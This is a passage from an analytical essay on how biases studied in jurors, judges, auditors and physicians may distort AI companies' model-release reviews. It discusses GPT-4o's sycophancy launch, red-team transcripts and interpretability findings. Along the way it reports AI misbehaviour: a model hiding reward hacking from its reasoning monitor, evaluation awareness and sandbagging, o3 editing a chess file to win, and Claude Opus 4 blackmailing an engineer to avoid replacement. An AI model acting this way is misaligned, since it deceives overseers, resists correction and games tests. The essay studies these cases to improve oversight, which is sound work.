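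The most sensible arrangement is for opponents to gather evidence and argue, and for people who have argued neither side to decide. This is an inference, because none of these researchers compared it with a review by neutral people alone. Spamann's justices heard both sides and gave an answer between the two, but nobody knows whether 40% was right. A company that has staff argue for release but appoints nobody to argue against it gets the bias of assigned sides without the wider search for evidence. Outside assessors embedded in the company can make up for this only if their task is broad enough to include looking for the strongest case against release.

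### Evidence-driven and verdict-driven deliberation

In evidence-driven deliberation, jurors first discuss the evidence and try to work out what happened, and they may hold a vote just to confirm what they have already agreed. In verdict-driven deliberation, they vote early and organise the discussion around the possible verdicts. According to *Jury Decision Making*, juries that must be unanimous are more likely to use the evidence-driven style and to deliberate thoroughly.

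Half of Ellsworth's juries voted almost at once. The other half talked for much longer first, and four of those never voted in the hour they had. Juries that postponed the vote brought out more facts and spent more time on the important issues, though their discussions were slightly less organised. This is consistent with earlier research by Hastie and colleagues, who suggested that people who have voted in public then spend their time defending that vote. But the juries chose when to vote, so those that postponed it may simply have had more careful jurors.

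The folded razor in the dead man's pocket illustrates what a longer discussion can do. Most juries mentioned it early and dropped it. Later, someone would suggest that the victim had folded it by reflex after being stabbed, or that a passer-by had put it there. The jury would eventually reject these ideas and agree that he had never drawn it. A few juries then considered the more useful question of whether Johnson could have believed that the victim had drawn it.

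In *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, Reardon (2008) compared verdict-driven and evidence-driven deliberation in an experiment. Participants watched a filmed trial, wrote an account of what they thought had happened, deliberated for about 30 minutes in one of the two styles, and then wrote their account again. Among students, verdict-driven discussion led to more consistent stories in the prosecution's favour when the prosecution's evidence was in story order, while evidence-driven discussion did so when the defence's evidence was in story order. Both results were reversed among community members.

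The story model doesn't obviously predict that reversal. Until someone replicates it, the safest reading is that neither style reliably keeps a group from being swayed by a well-told story. Postponing the vote is worthwhile because it probably brings more evidence into the discussion, but the group may still misweigh that evidence.

### Which errors discussion corrects

Ellsworth's juries were good at correcting mistakes about facts. After an hour, no jury was still wrong about an important fact. Jurors also did better on a factual test than people who had watched the trial without deliberating, but no better on the judge's instructions. When a jury changed its mind about the law, it went from wrong to right 52% of the time and from right to wrong 48% of the time. Whoever spoke most forcefully usually prevailed. On two juries, people who had voted not guilty switched to manslaughter because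 others persuaded them that self-defence was the same as involuntary manslaughter.

In a deployment review, the definition of a threshold is the nearest equivalent to a judge's instructions to a jury. A committee will probably notice a misquoted test score, but it may be less likely to notice when a confident member confuses doubling researchers' productivity with doubling the rate of AI progress. Members should therefore have the exact wording of the definition in front of them.

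Discussion can also make errors of reasoning worse. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed comparisons of groups and individuals and found that neither is consistently more biased. One of their examples is the conjunction error, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a shorter version of it. Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins tested people individually and then in groups of four. When three of the four had avoided the error alone, the group still made it in 58% of 65 cases. After discussion, a release committee may likewise accept a detailed account of a model that most of its members would have doubted alone.

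*Accentuation of information processes and biases in group judgments* found a similar result for base rates, meaning how common something is before the particular case is considered. When individuals neglected base rates, groups neglected them even more. In a deployment review, this could lead a committee to ignore how rare harmful models are, or how often models of a certain kind have caused trouble.

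Majority voting alone can magnify a shared bias. Suppose a bias raises the share of reviewers who favour release from 45% to 55%, and a company forms committees of five at random from those reviewers. If each committee follows its initial majority, the share of committees that release the model rises from 41% to 59%, an increase of almost 19 points from a 10-point bias. If the bias instead raises individual support from 5% to 15%, the share of committees that release the model rises only from 0.1% to 2.7%. Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999), in *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries*, tested this pattern with prejudicial publicity about a legal case and found, as predicted, that juries were more biased than individual jurors when the case was close and less biased when it was lopsided.

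A group can also decide badly because its members don't combine what they each know. Collins, in *Group decision making*, describes a study by Stasser and Titus in which groups chose between candidates for president of a student government. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each member's share favoured a worse candidate, groups rarely chose the best one, although their members still had all the information between them. Specialists on a release committee start in a similar position, since the red-teamer and the interpretability researcher may each know something important that the other doesn't.

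Sometimes a group reaches the right answer for a poor reason. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, asked mock juries to choose between two opposing experts, one of whom relied on better research. Groups were more likely to side with the better expert when jurors who already favored that expert talked relatively more about peripheral matters such as credentials. A reviewer who thinks an evaluation is badly designed may therefore persuade colleagues more easily by also mentioning who designed it, but this helps only if the reviewer is right about the evaluation.

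### When some members have already stated a view

In most of this research, everyone started the discussion with the same information, but Ruva and Guenther (2017), in *Keep your Bias to Yourself*, studied groups in which only some members were biased beforehand. They exposed 648 students to publicity that was damaging to a defendant, damaging to the victim, or irrelevant. About a week later, the students watched the trial of a woman accused of murdering her husband and deliberated in 126 small juries.

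Juries in which about half the members had seen publicity against the defendant, and the rest only irrelevant material, reached verdicts similar to those of juries in which everyone had seen the publicity. The neutral jurors had taken on the bias instead of reducing it. Juries that combined people exposed to opposing publicity could reach less biased verdicts. According to *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*, CONCEPT Professional Training's summary of the study, 84% of jurors who had seen publicity against the victim voted not guilty after deliberating with others who had seen the same publicity, compared with 64% on mixed juries. But deliberating with people exposed to a different slant had little or no effect on how jurors interpreted the evidence.

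If two members of a release committee have already told colleagues that the model is safe and the other three are undecided, the study gives little reason to expect the undecided members to correct the other two. Adding someone who thinks the model should be held back might lead to a more balanced vote, but members could still misread individual findings. They could then choose the wrong safeguards, because the right filter or restriction depends on which findings are sound.

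The two members have already stated their view, but the chair can still keep it from determining what the group discusses. Before anyone recommends a decision, each specialist could report what the others are unlikely to know, the two members could list the weaknesses in their own case, and the undecided members could write down their judgements privately. An early show of hands would instead commit the undecided members to a public position before they have heard the evidence.

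## Whether findings about jurors apply to deployment reviewers

The argument for applying the jury research to AI companies has three premises:

1. Reviewers face the jurors' task. They too must combine a lot of evidence that arrives in pieces, conflicts, and means different things depending on the rest.
2. The distortions come from the ordinary way people combine such evidence, and not from jurors' lack of expertise.
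3. Nothing in a deployment review reliably corrects them.

If all three are true, reviewers will misweigh evidence in much the same ways as jurors do.

### Forecasts and past events

Deployment reviewers work with the kind of evidence that, according to Hastie and Pennington, leads jurors to build a story. Test scores, transcripts and staff surveys come from different teams, leave gaps, and have to be interpreted in light of one another.

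Unlike jurors, who judge past events, deployment reviewers make forecasts. Hastie and Pennington wrote that only further research could show in what other settings people decide the way jurors do.

The experiment on the engagement present found coherence shifts in a forecast. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (2018) describes another forecasting experiment, in which people decided whether to invest in a resort hotel based only on the probability that it would fail financially. They rated each new item of information and then updated the probability. They read each new item as more favourable to whichever choice they were already leaning towards.

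*Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews similar results for decisions such as whether to evacuate after a warning that a dam may fail. People distorted precise numbers as well as descriptions. Some distorted the possible outcomes so much that one option seemed better whatever the probability of failure. If a release reviewer did this, the probability of harm would no longer affect their decision.

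These experiments usually ask people for their leaning after every item, which might create a leaning they would not otherwise have had. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* reports an experiment with 223 people in which the researchers removed those questions. People's final choices did not change significantly.

It is less clear that reviewers will build stories as jurors do. A capability score, such as 70% on a set of chemistry questions, gives them little to build one from because it doesn't describe a model pursuing a goal. A claim about a model's motives gives them more to work with. For example, a scheming model has a goal, acts on it and hides it, which is close to the sequence of goal, action and consequence that jurors use to organise testimony. Reviewers who consider such a claim also have to explain past events, such as why a model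 passed a test or why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The story model therefore predicts that narrative bias will be worse when reviewers judge deception than when they judge skill at chemistry. But reviewers who suspect that an AI model is hiding its abilities can make even a low chemistry score part of a story.

### Judges and regulators

If the distortions came from jurors' lack of expertise, professionals should be less prone to them. In a pilot study, Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges responding to two of the trials already shown to mock jurors. The judges also built narratives, but spent much more time than the jurors on witness credibility and the strength of inferences, which jurors tend to underweight.

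The judges also knew from the start what each likely verdict required. They looked for evidence on the decisive issues and filled any gaps by inference. At the end, they usually compared the case with earlier ones instead of checking each legal requirement. For example, a judge might reason that a typical barroom brawl can't be first-degree murder.

Four judges are too few to establish much. Their shortcut would also be riskier in an AI company, because a release committee has few earlier models to compare with a new one. In *Before You Make That Big Decision*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2011) warn executives that relying on one or a few analogies almost always leads to wrong conclusions.

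Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, studied 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 lay people in Poland. Participants read summaries of six real criminal cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part. The part they read last had more influence on their ratings of guilt. When they also rated the first part before reading the second, their final judgments moved further toward the second.

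The researchers found no evidence that the legal professionals were less prone to either effect than the lay people. But the tests for differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so the study doesn't show that the groups were equally biased.

Regulators' work is closer to a deployment review than jurors' work is. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports experiments in which 86 students and 77 professional regulators judged whether the chief executive of a bankrupt organisation had mismanaged it. Nine items of evidence suggested mismanagement and nine suggested the opposite. Both groups gave more weight to whatever they read last, and the effect was slightly larger among the regulators. However, the students made twice as many mistakes when recalling the evidence. Almost half of the regulators made none, compared with 8% of the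 students.

The participants could not take notes or go back to earlier items, which probably increased the influence of the last ones. Deployment reviewers can reread the file. An order effect also doesn't prove that people's leanings changed how they read the evidence, because recent items may be easier to remember.

### Auditors and physicians

Studies of auditors and physicians have measured how much people distort new information in favour of whichever option is ahead. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* (Russo, Meloy and Wilks, 2000) found that both professions did this, but auditors did so significantly less. The study tested 90 auditors and 76 pharmaceutical salespeople, according to INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes – Says Study of Two Professions* (2000). Each person made one decision from their own work and two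 others, such as choosing a dry cleaner. Participants distorted information almost as much in the professional decisions as in the others. Knowing the subject therefore did little to reduce distortion, although something about auditors, whether their training or the kind of person who takes the job, seems to have helped.

In *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, Keenan and colleagues (2012) gave 102 physicians three patient cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The opening information favoured one diagnosis, and the physicians then rated a series of neutral findings. Another 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, outside any case, as an unbiased baseline. The distortion was small. On a 21-point scale, it averaged 1.04 points among physicians with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 among those with less experience.

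In the third case, the physicians also saw findings that opposed their initial leaning, and 56% of those who had followed the opening information kept their diagnosis. Even without bias, about half might be expected to do so, because the evidence as a whole was roughly balanced. The opposing findings were the same ones the researchers had used to steer other physicians towards the rival diagnosis.

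Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, asked 96 physicians to rate separately how well each finding supported each of two diagnoses. Compared with a control group, they underrated support for the trailing diagnosis by 0.89 points on an 11-point scale. They overrated support for the leading one by only 0.20 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students whom Engel and Glöckner assigned to argue a side also seemed to distort the evidence mainly by playing down what went against their side.

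This pattern may partly result from how it was measured. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016), 50 physicians thought aloud, and the type of rating scale appeared to affect how much they disparaged the diagnosis they favored less.

Experts show the same kinds of distortion as lay people, but the amount varies between professions. Nurek and colleagues note that the distortion found in family physicians is among the lowest in the literature. Safety researchers may resemble auditors more than salespeople, but scientific training may not prevent distortion. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* cites observations of research biologists who were quick to suspect an error in their data collection when the data contradicted their hypotheses.

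The same article describes a problem that AI companies share with drug companies. Executives must decide whether to pay for a drug's development, but the only credible estimates of its chances of success come from the scientists who invented it, who may be too optimistic.

### Thresholds and written reasons

Setting the standard for deployment in advance does not necessarily prevent reviewers from adjusting how they assess the evidence. When Simon, Snow and Read changed the standard of proof in their theft case, the pattern of coherence shifts stayed the same.

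Deciding in advance what each result means may work better. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* reports that distortion fell almost to zero when people had already evaluated an item outside the context of the decision. A threshold could have a similar effect if it stated which score on which test counts as crossing it, but Anthropic's thresholds are not yet that specific.

The evidence on whether writing reasons reduces bias is mixed. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested how Chinese judges reacted to a biasing detail about a defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it, and a forced period of deliberation had a similar effect. When judges delegated the writing, as some do to law clerks, their bias grew stronger.

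Anthropic's executives also delegated the writing of the company's former Capability Reports to staff, then made the decision themselves. The comparison with clerks isn't exact, because a clerk often justifies a decision the judge has already made, whereas the staff wrote before the decision. But in both cases the decision-maker misses the chance to discover, while writing, that the reasoning doesn't hold up.

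Written reasons can also conceal a bias. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that judges influenced by improper factors may use various legal techniques to rationalise their decisions. A well-argued release memo is therefore weak evidence that its arguments determined the recommendation.

### Accountability

Psychologists call people accountable when they expect to have to explain a judgment to someone. The third experiment in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* involved 85 judges and other legal professionals. Those who expected to explain their judgments face to face recalled more arguments correctly and made fewer factual mistakes, but were no better at relating the arguments to one another. The paper's abstract also reports that accountability removed the order effect, but a modest remaining effect could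 easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

Russo, Meloy and Wilks found that accountability resembling a supervisor's review reduced distortion somewhat among salespeople but not among auditors, who seemed to behave as if they were always accountable. More scrutiny may likewise do little to reduce distortion among safety staff who already expect outside scrutiny.

Companies could hold reviewers accountable for how they reached a decision or for how it turned out. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* reports three studies in which accountability for the process led to better judgments than accountability for the outcome in relatively simple tasks. The advantage did not extend to complex tasks in which people had to interpret pieces of information together, as deployment reviewers must.

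Accountability can also do harm if reviewers know what their superiors think. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, Wilks (2002) examined this risk in auditors judging whether a company could stay in business. Auditing firms had begun reviewing work in progress, so junior auditors learned their supervisors' views earlier. An AI company creates the same conditions if its chief executive announces a launch date before the safety staff finish reading the results.

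High stakes may not reduce distortion either. According to *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, paying people to be accurate increased it, apparently because the reward put them in a good mood. This happened even when the payment depended on how accurately they evaluated each item.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people cannot see their own biases but can spot them in others, so a company can catch errors by having someone independent examine how a team reached its recommendation. Experiments support the first claim. After researchers explained the distortion to participants, the participants' estimates of how much of it they had just shown were essentially uncorrelated with the true amount.

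The optimistic half is less certain. According to INFORMS, the researchers warn that even supervisors may miss distortion if they know less than their subordinates. This is a particular problem for outside assessors who can't speak freely to a company's staff.

Disagreement within a group looks more promising as a protection against distortion. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* cites research in which groups showed no distortion as long as their members held opposing positions. Once everyone leaned the same way, groups showed much more distortion than individuals. A release committee therefore can't count on this protection when its members agree from the start.

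### Weak feedback from past releases

Experienced physicians showed less distortion, but deployment reviewers may not improve with practice in the same way, because a release committee may never learn whether its decision was right. Physicians often find out what was wrong with a patient.

Suppose a committee thinks each release has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, when the true figure is 6%. If releases are independent, the chance that ten in a row cause no serious harm is 82% at the committee's figure and 54% at the true one. The committee will therefore probably see a clean record, which favours its mistaken estimate by a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Even about 55 harmless releases in a row would give a ratio of only 10, so the record is a poor guide to which figure is right.

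Holding back a model gives reviewers even less feedback, because nobody sees what it would have done. A committee that overestimates the danger of the models it holds back may never find out. Releasing a model with safeguards also gives unclear feedback, since an uneventful year could mean that the model was harmless or that the safeguards worked.

A clean record may make the committee more confident than it should be. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports three experiments in which physicians who were more certain at the start requested less information, evaluated it with more bias and changed their diagnosis less often. Overconfident reviewers may likewise order fewer tests of the next model and discount the results that worry them.

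### From other professions to AI reviewers

The participants in these experiments were students, lawyers, judges, regulators, auditors, salespeople and physicians, not people who approve AI models, so applying the findings to AI reviewers relies on analogy. Cases from AI companies can show that reviewers misweigh evidence, as METR thought Anthropic had done with its staff survey, but it is rarely possible to tell why from a single case. A team might find a poor survey persuasive because it fits a comforting story, or because nobody on the team knows much about survey design.

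The analogy between jurors and deployment reviewers is strongest for coherence shifts, which also occur in forecasts, with precise numbers and among professionals. It is weaker for stories, because most research on them concerns past events. A company can't use the analogy to predict how large either effect will be among its own reviewers.

A company could measure this in its own reviewers, using the unrelated customer complaint from the invented case. It would randomly choose two groups of safety staff and show the complaint to only one. Both groups would rate how strongly a clean evaluation suggests that a model is safe. If the group that saw the complaint gave reliably lower ratings, the company would have direct evidence of a coherence shift.

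## How scores, red-team reports and interpretability findings can be misweighed

No AI company seems to have published an experiment of this kind on its own reviewers. The best evidence of reviewers' mistakes comes from a few decisions that companies later explained in public.

### Good scores and the GPT-4o update

A score shows how well a model did on a fixed set of tasks, usually compared with another model or with people. Samadi (2026) argues in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that a score can support such a limited comparison but still be weak evidence for a broad claim of safety. Reviewers go wrong when they use a good score to draw conclusions about something the test didn't measure, and this mistake usually favours release.

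Reviewers can also misjudge a risk by reading only its label and not the results behind it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o rated the model's persuasion risk as medium. As Samadi points out, its written messages had only "marginally" crossed the line from low to medium, and its voice had stayed in the low band. A reviewer who saw only the label would overestimate the risk from the voice. If the written messages had fallen just short of the line, a reviewer who saw only the label "low" would not have known how close they came.

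In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence its reviewers had before the launch:

- Offline evaluations, which test a model on stored sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
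- Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings and habits. They seemed to like it.
- Experts who had spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", gave a less favourable report. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The experts did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its deployment evaluations measured it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few subjective warnings, and it chose to launch.

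The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The good results were much weaker evidence about sycophancy than they seemed. The offline evaluations did not test for it, so a sycophantic update was about as likely to pass them as any other, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. The good result in the user test, which OpenAI counted as a reason to launch, may even have been evidence of sycophancy, since people often like a chatbot that agrees with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sycophantic update does well with users 80% of the time and an ordinary update 60% of the time. A good result then raises the odds of sycophancy by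 a third.

OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. It now thinks this weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also measured users' approval, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault that came from training the model to win approval.

*Does Counting Change What Counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason why OpenAI's reviewers gave more weight to the numbers. In 21 experiments, people faced a trade-off with one side given as a number and the other as a description. Whichever side had the number, people leaned towards the option that did better on that side. OpenAI's reviewers were weighing numbers against a feeling, so the same tendency may have influenced them. But they may also have trusted the user test because it came from users, or been reluctant to delay a finished update.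 The published account isn't enough to separate these explanations.

OpenAI then said it would change its launch rules to treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a qualitative judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let some users volunteer to try certain updates early.

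### A story told after the outcome

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a computer outage and thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Most readers will probably agree, because the account has the elements of a convincing story: experts sense trouble, managers trust the numbers, the experts turn out to be right, and the company learns to listen.

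A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had instead said that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not mention the testers' unease. The two explanations are compatible, but the earlier one suggests a lesson about how to train a model, while the later one suggests a lesson about whom to believe before a launch.

The second lesson depends on how often OpenAI's testers felt that an update was slightly off when nothing was wrong with it, a figure OpenAI has not published. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault in their behaviour, and that testers express unease about 80% of those. If they also express unease about 10% of sound updates, the likelihood ratio of their unease is 8 and the probability of a fault rises to 30%. If they express it about half of all sound updates, the ratio is 1.6 and the probability rises only to 7.8%.

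If we also assume that launching a faulty update is ten times as bad as delaying a sound one, OpenAI should hold an update when the probability of a fault is above about 9%. The decision to launch was therefore wrong if its testers seldom raise false alarms but right if they often do, whatever the outcome. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate even if it published the testers' notes on all of them.

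Knowing the outcome also makes a vague warning look more precise. "Slightly off" could have described coldness, wordiness or many other faults, and it would have looked like an accurate prediction of any of them. OpenAI later wrote that the testers "were picking up on a blind spot" in its other measurements, which may be true, but the testers had not said what the blind spot was.

The changed rules could still be sensible. A week's delay does little harm, and unease is reason enough to run one more test. But the rules also make it easier to commit the opposite error of blocking a sound model because of a feeling. OpenAI could find out how reliably such feelings predict problems by having testers record them before every launch and comparing their notes with what happened later.

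### Clean results that become less informative

The less likely a test or monitor is to catch a problem, the less reassuring it is when it finds nothing wrong. The chance of catching a problem can fall even while the results keep improving.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened at Google. During a small training run that did not contribute to any product, engineers accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly.

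Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects a rise in the number of shortcuts, these figures imply the following for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

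| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Shortcuts the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall in hacking words therefore mostly reflects a change in how the model wrote, and a reviewer who tracked only those words would have thought the penalty was working.

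The same figures show how much the evidence weakened over the run, if we assume that a model which solves a problem honestly never mentions cheating. At the start, reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut cut the odds that the model had taken one to about a ninth of their prior value. By the end, reasoning that looked the same cut them only to a little over a third.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, Google found that the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from a single comparison. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The episode shows a fault in the evidence rather than in the reviewers, since Google noticed what had happened. We can only infer that reviewers elsewhere would be misled by such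 a trend, but they would need data on the solutions themselves to avoid it.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can weaken a clean result in a similar way. Tests often contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a dilemma with one obvious temptation. A model that notices them may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, so the result may not show the reviewer how the model will act once deployed.

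If a model recognises every test but acts the same way regardless, its test results are still a good guide to its behaviour in use. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

A model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

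Overlooking evaluation awareness usually makes reviewers too willing to release a model, but it can also make them too cautious. A model that thinks an artificial scenario is a puzzle or a game may break rules it would follow in real work, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

Reviewers can also make too much of evaluation awareness. A reviewer who suspects a model of hiding its behaviour may treat a clean result as a sign of deception and a bad result as proof, so that no result could count against the suspicion. If dangerous models behave well in tests, a clean result can be nearly worthless as evidence of safety, but it is evidence of danger only if dangerous models pass more often than harmless ones. A reviewer who treats a clean result as evidence of danger should have a reason to think that harmless models fail more often.

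### One transcript and many attempts

A red-team report usually includes the worst thing the red-teamers found, so a reviewer may judge the model by one memorable transcript and ignore how many attempts it took to produce it.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces. One could tell much the same story about the older model o1-preview, but o3 hacked its environment in 88% of its runs, while o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs. A reviewer who read one transcript from each model would miss this difference in how often they did this. Palisade later revised its figures, after the press had circulated the old ones.

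How much a single transcript should count depends on how many attempts the red-teamers made. Suppose a dangerous model fails in 1% of attempts and a safer one in 0.1%. In 100 attempts, testers have a 63% chance of finding at least one failure in the dangerous model and a 10% chance in the safer one, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of almost 7. In 2,000 attempts, they are practically certain to find one in the dangerous model and have an 86% chance in the safer one, so the ratio falls below 1.2. A transcript of one failure is therefore fairly strong evidence of danger after 100 attempts but almost worthless after 2,000, unless the report also includes the number of other failures.

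A reported rate applies only to the situations the testers chose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a test set in a fictional company, where the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one version of the test, the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Anthropic also called such extreme actions rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models. The 84% describes behavior in this one version of the test, while "rare" describes the model's behavior more generally, so a reviewer who remembers only one of them could misjudge the risk.

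The transcript may lead a reviewer to hold back a model that is no worse than its predecessors. Psychology would predict this, since vivid material can affect people strongly. But it is only an inference, because none of these cases shows a reviewer changing their judgment after reading a transcript.

A reviewer can make the reverse mistake by dismissing a rare failure. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, a failure that occurred once in a million conversations would happen 500 times a week. It may be tolerable for a model to give 500 rude replies a week, but not to give instructions that could kill someone that often. Reviewers therefore have to weigh the failure rate together with the harm and the scale of use, and a transcript is often the best evidence of the harm.

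The average failure rate is almost irrelevant when an attacker can repeat the failure at will. If red-teamers try 10,000 tricks and one makes the model help with a cyberattack every time, an attacker needs only that one. A reviewer should ask whether each transcript shows an accident that users will encounter at some rate or a method that someone could copy.

### The appeal of an explanation from inside the model

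Interpretability research can reveal things about a model that its outputs don't show, such as whether it treats a scenario as fake. But the findings are explanations of how the model works, and people may find such explanations more persuasive than they should.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one. Some explanations also included neuroscience that added nothing to the logic. People without expertise, including students taking a neuroscience course, found explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, and the effect was largest for the circular ones. Neuroscience experts did not show this effect.

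The result has held up in later work. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, tested 385 students in four experiments. Irrelevant neuroscience made both good and circular explanations more appealing, and had a stronger effect than irrelevant material from social science or prestigious natural sciences. Being better at analytical thinking did not protect students from this effect.

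The evidence for a related claim about pictures is much weaker. In 2008 McCabe and Castel reported that people rated an article's reasoning more highly when a brain image accompanied it. Michael and colleagues (2013), in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original results, the image had little or no effect. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that brain scans added nothing to the effect of the text. A colourful diagram of a model's internal activity is therefore probably less likely to mislead a committee than the caption beneath it.

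The effect may extend beyond neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, found that people tend to prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science even when the reference is irrelevant, as when an explanation in biology brings in chemistry. An explanation of a model's behaviour in terms of its internal features has the same form. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with interpretability findings and people who review AI models, so applying them to deployment reviews is an inference. If it holds, committee members who don't work on interpretability are the most likely to give these findings too much weight, and those who do should be able to warn them.

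Suppose a report says that a model lied and that an internal "deception" feature was active at the time. Researchers often name a feature after the kind of text that activates it. If they named this one because it is active in deceptive text, its activity may only confirm that the text was deceptive. The feature sounds like the cause of the lie, and it may be, but the reviewer would need further evidence to know. Feature names can also mislead people. The features that Anthropic associated with panic in Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have made less of an impression if they had been identified only by number.

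This error can bias a committee for or against deployment. A feature called "panic" may alarm the committee, and hearing that no deception feature was active may reassure it too much, particularly if nobody has checked how often such features miss real deception.

Experiments that change a model's internals provide better evidence than a list of active features, as the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, shows. The model misbehaved much less than its predecessors in tests, but it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. According to its system card, Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns connected with recognising artificial scenarios, some of which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such patterns and ran tests again, the model in some cases misbehaved more often, and the increase was larger than when they suppressed random patterns.

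After the experiment, the good scores deserved less weight, because some of the improvement probably came from the model's ability to recognise tests. But the increase in misbehaviour was moderate, and Anthropic still thought the model had improved. Without the experiment, a reviewer could only have guessed how much to discount the scores. The comparison with random patterns matters because almost any interference might make a model behave worse. Even so, suppressing a pattern may have had side effects, and the researchers may not have found every pattern that helps the model recognise a test.

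### Conflicting evidence on biological weapons

Reviewers can misweigh evidence even when every source is sound. In biology, the results of careful studies published in the same month seem to conflict on how much AI helps people without training.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

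*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a very different result for tasks done on a computer. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high, which is still a large effect. AI made no clear difference on one of the benchmarks, which asked for long written answers about virology.

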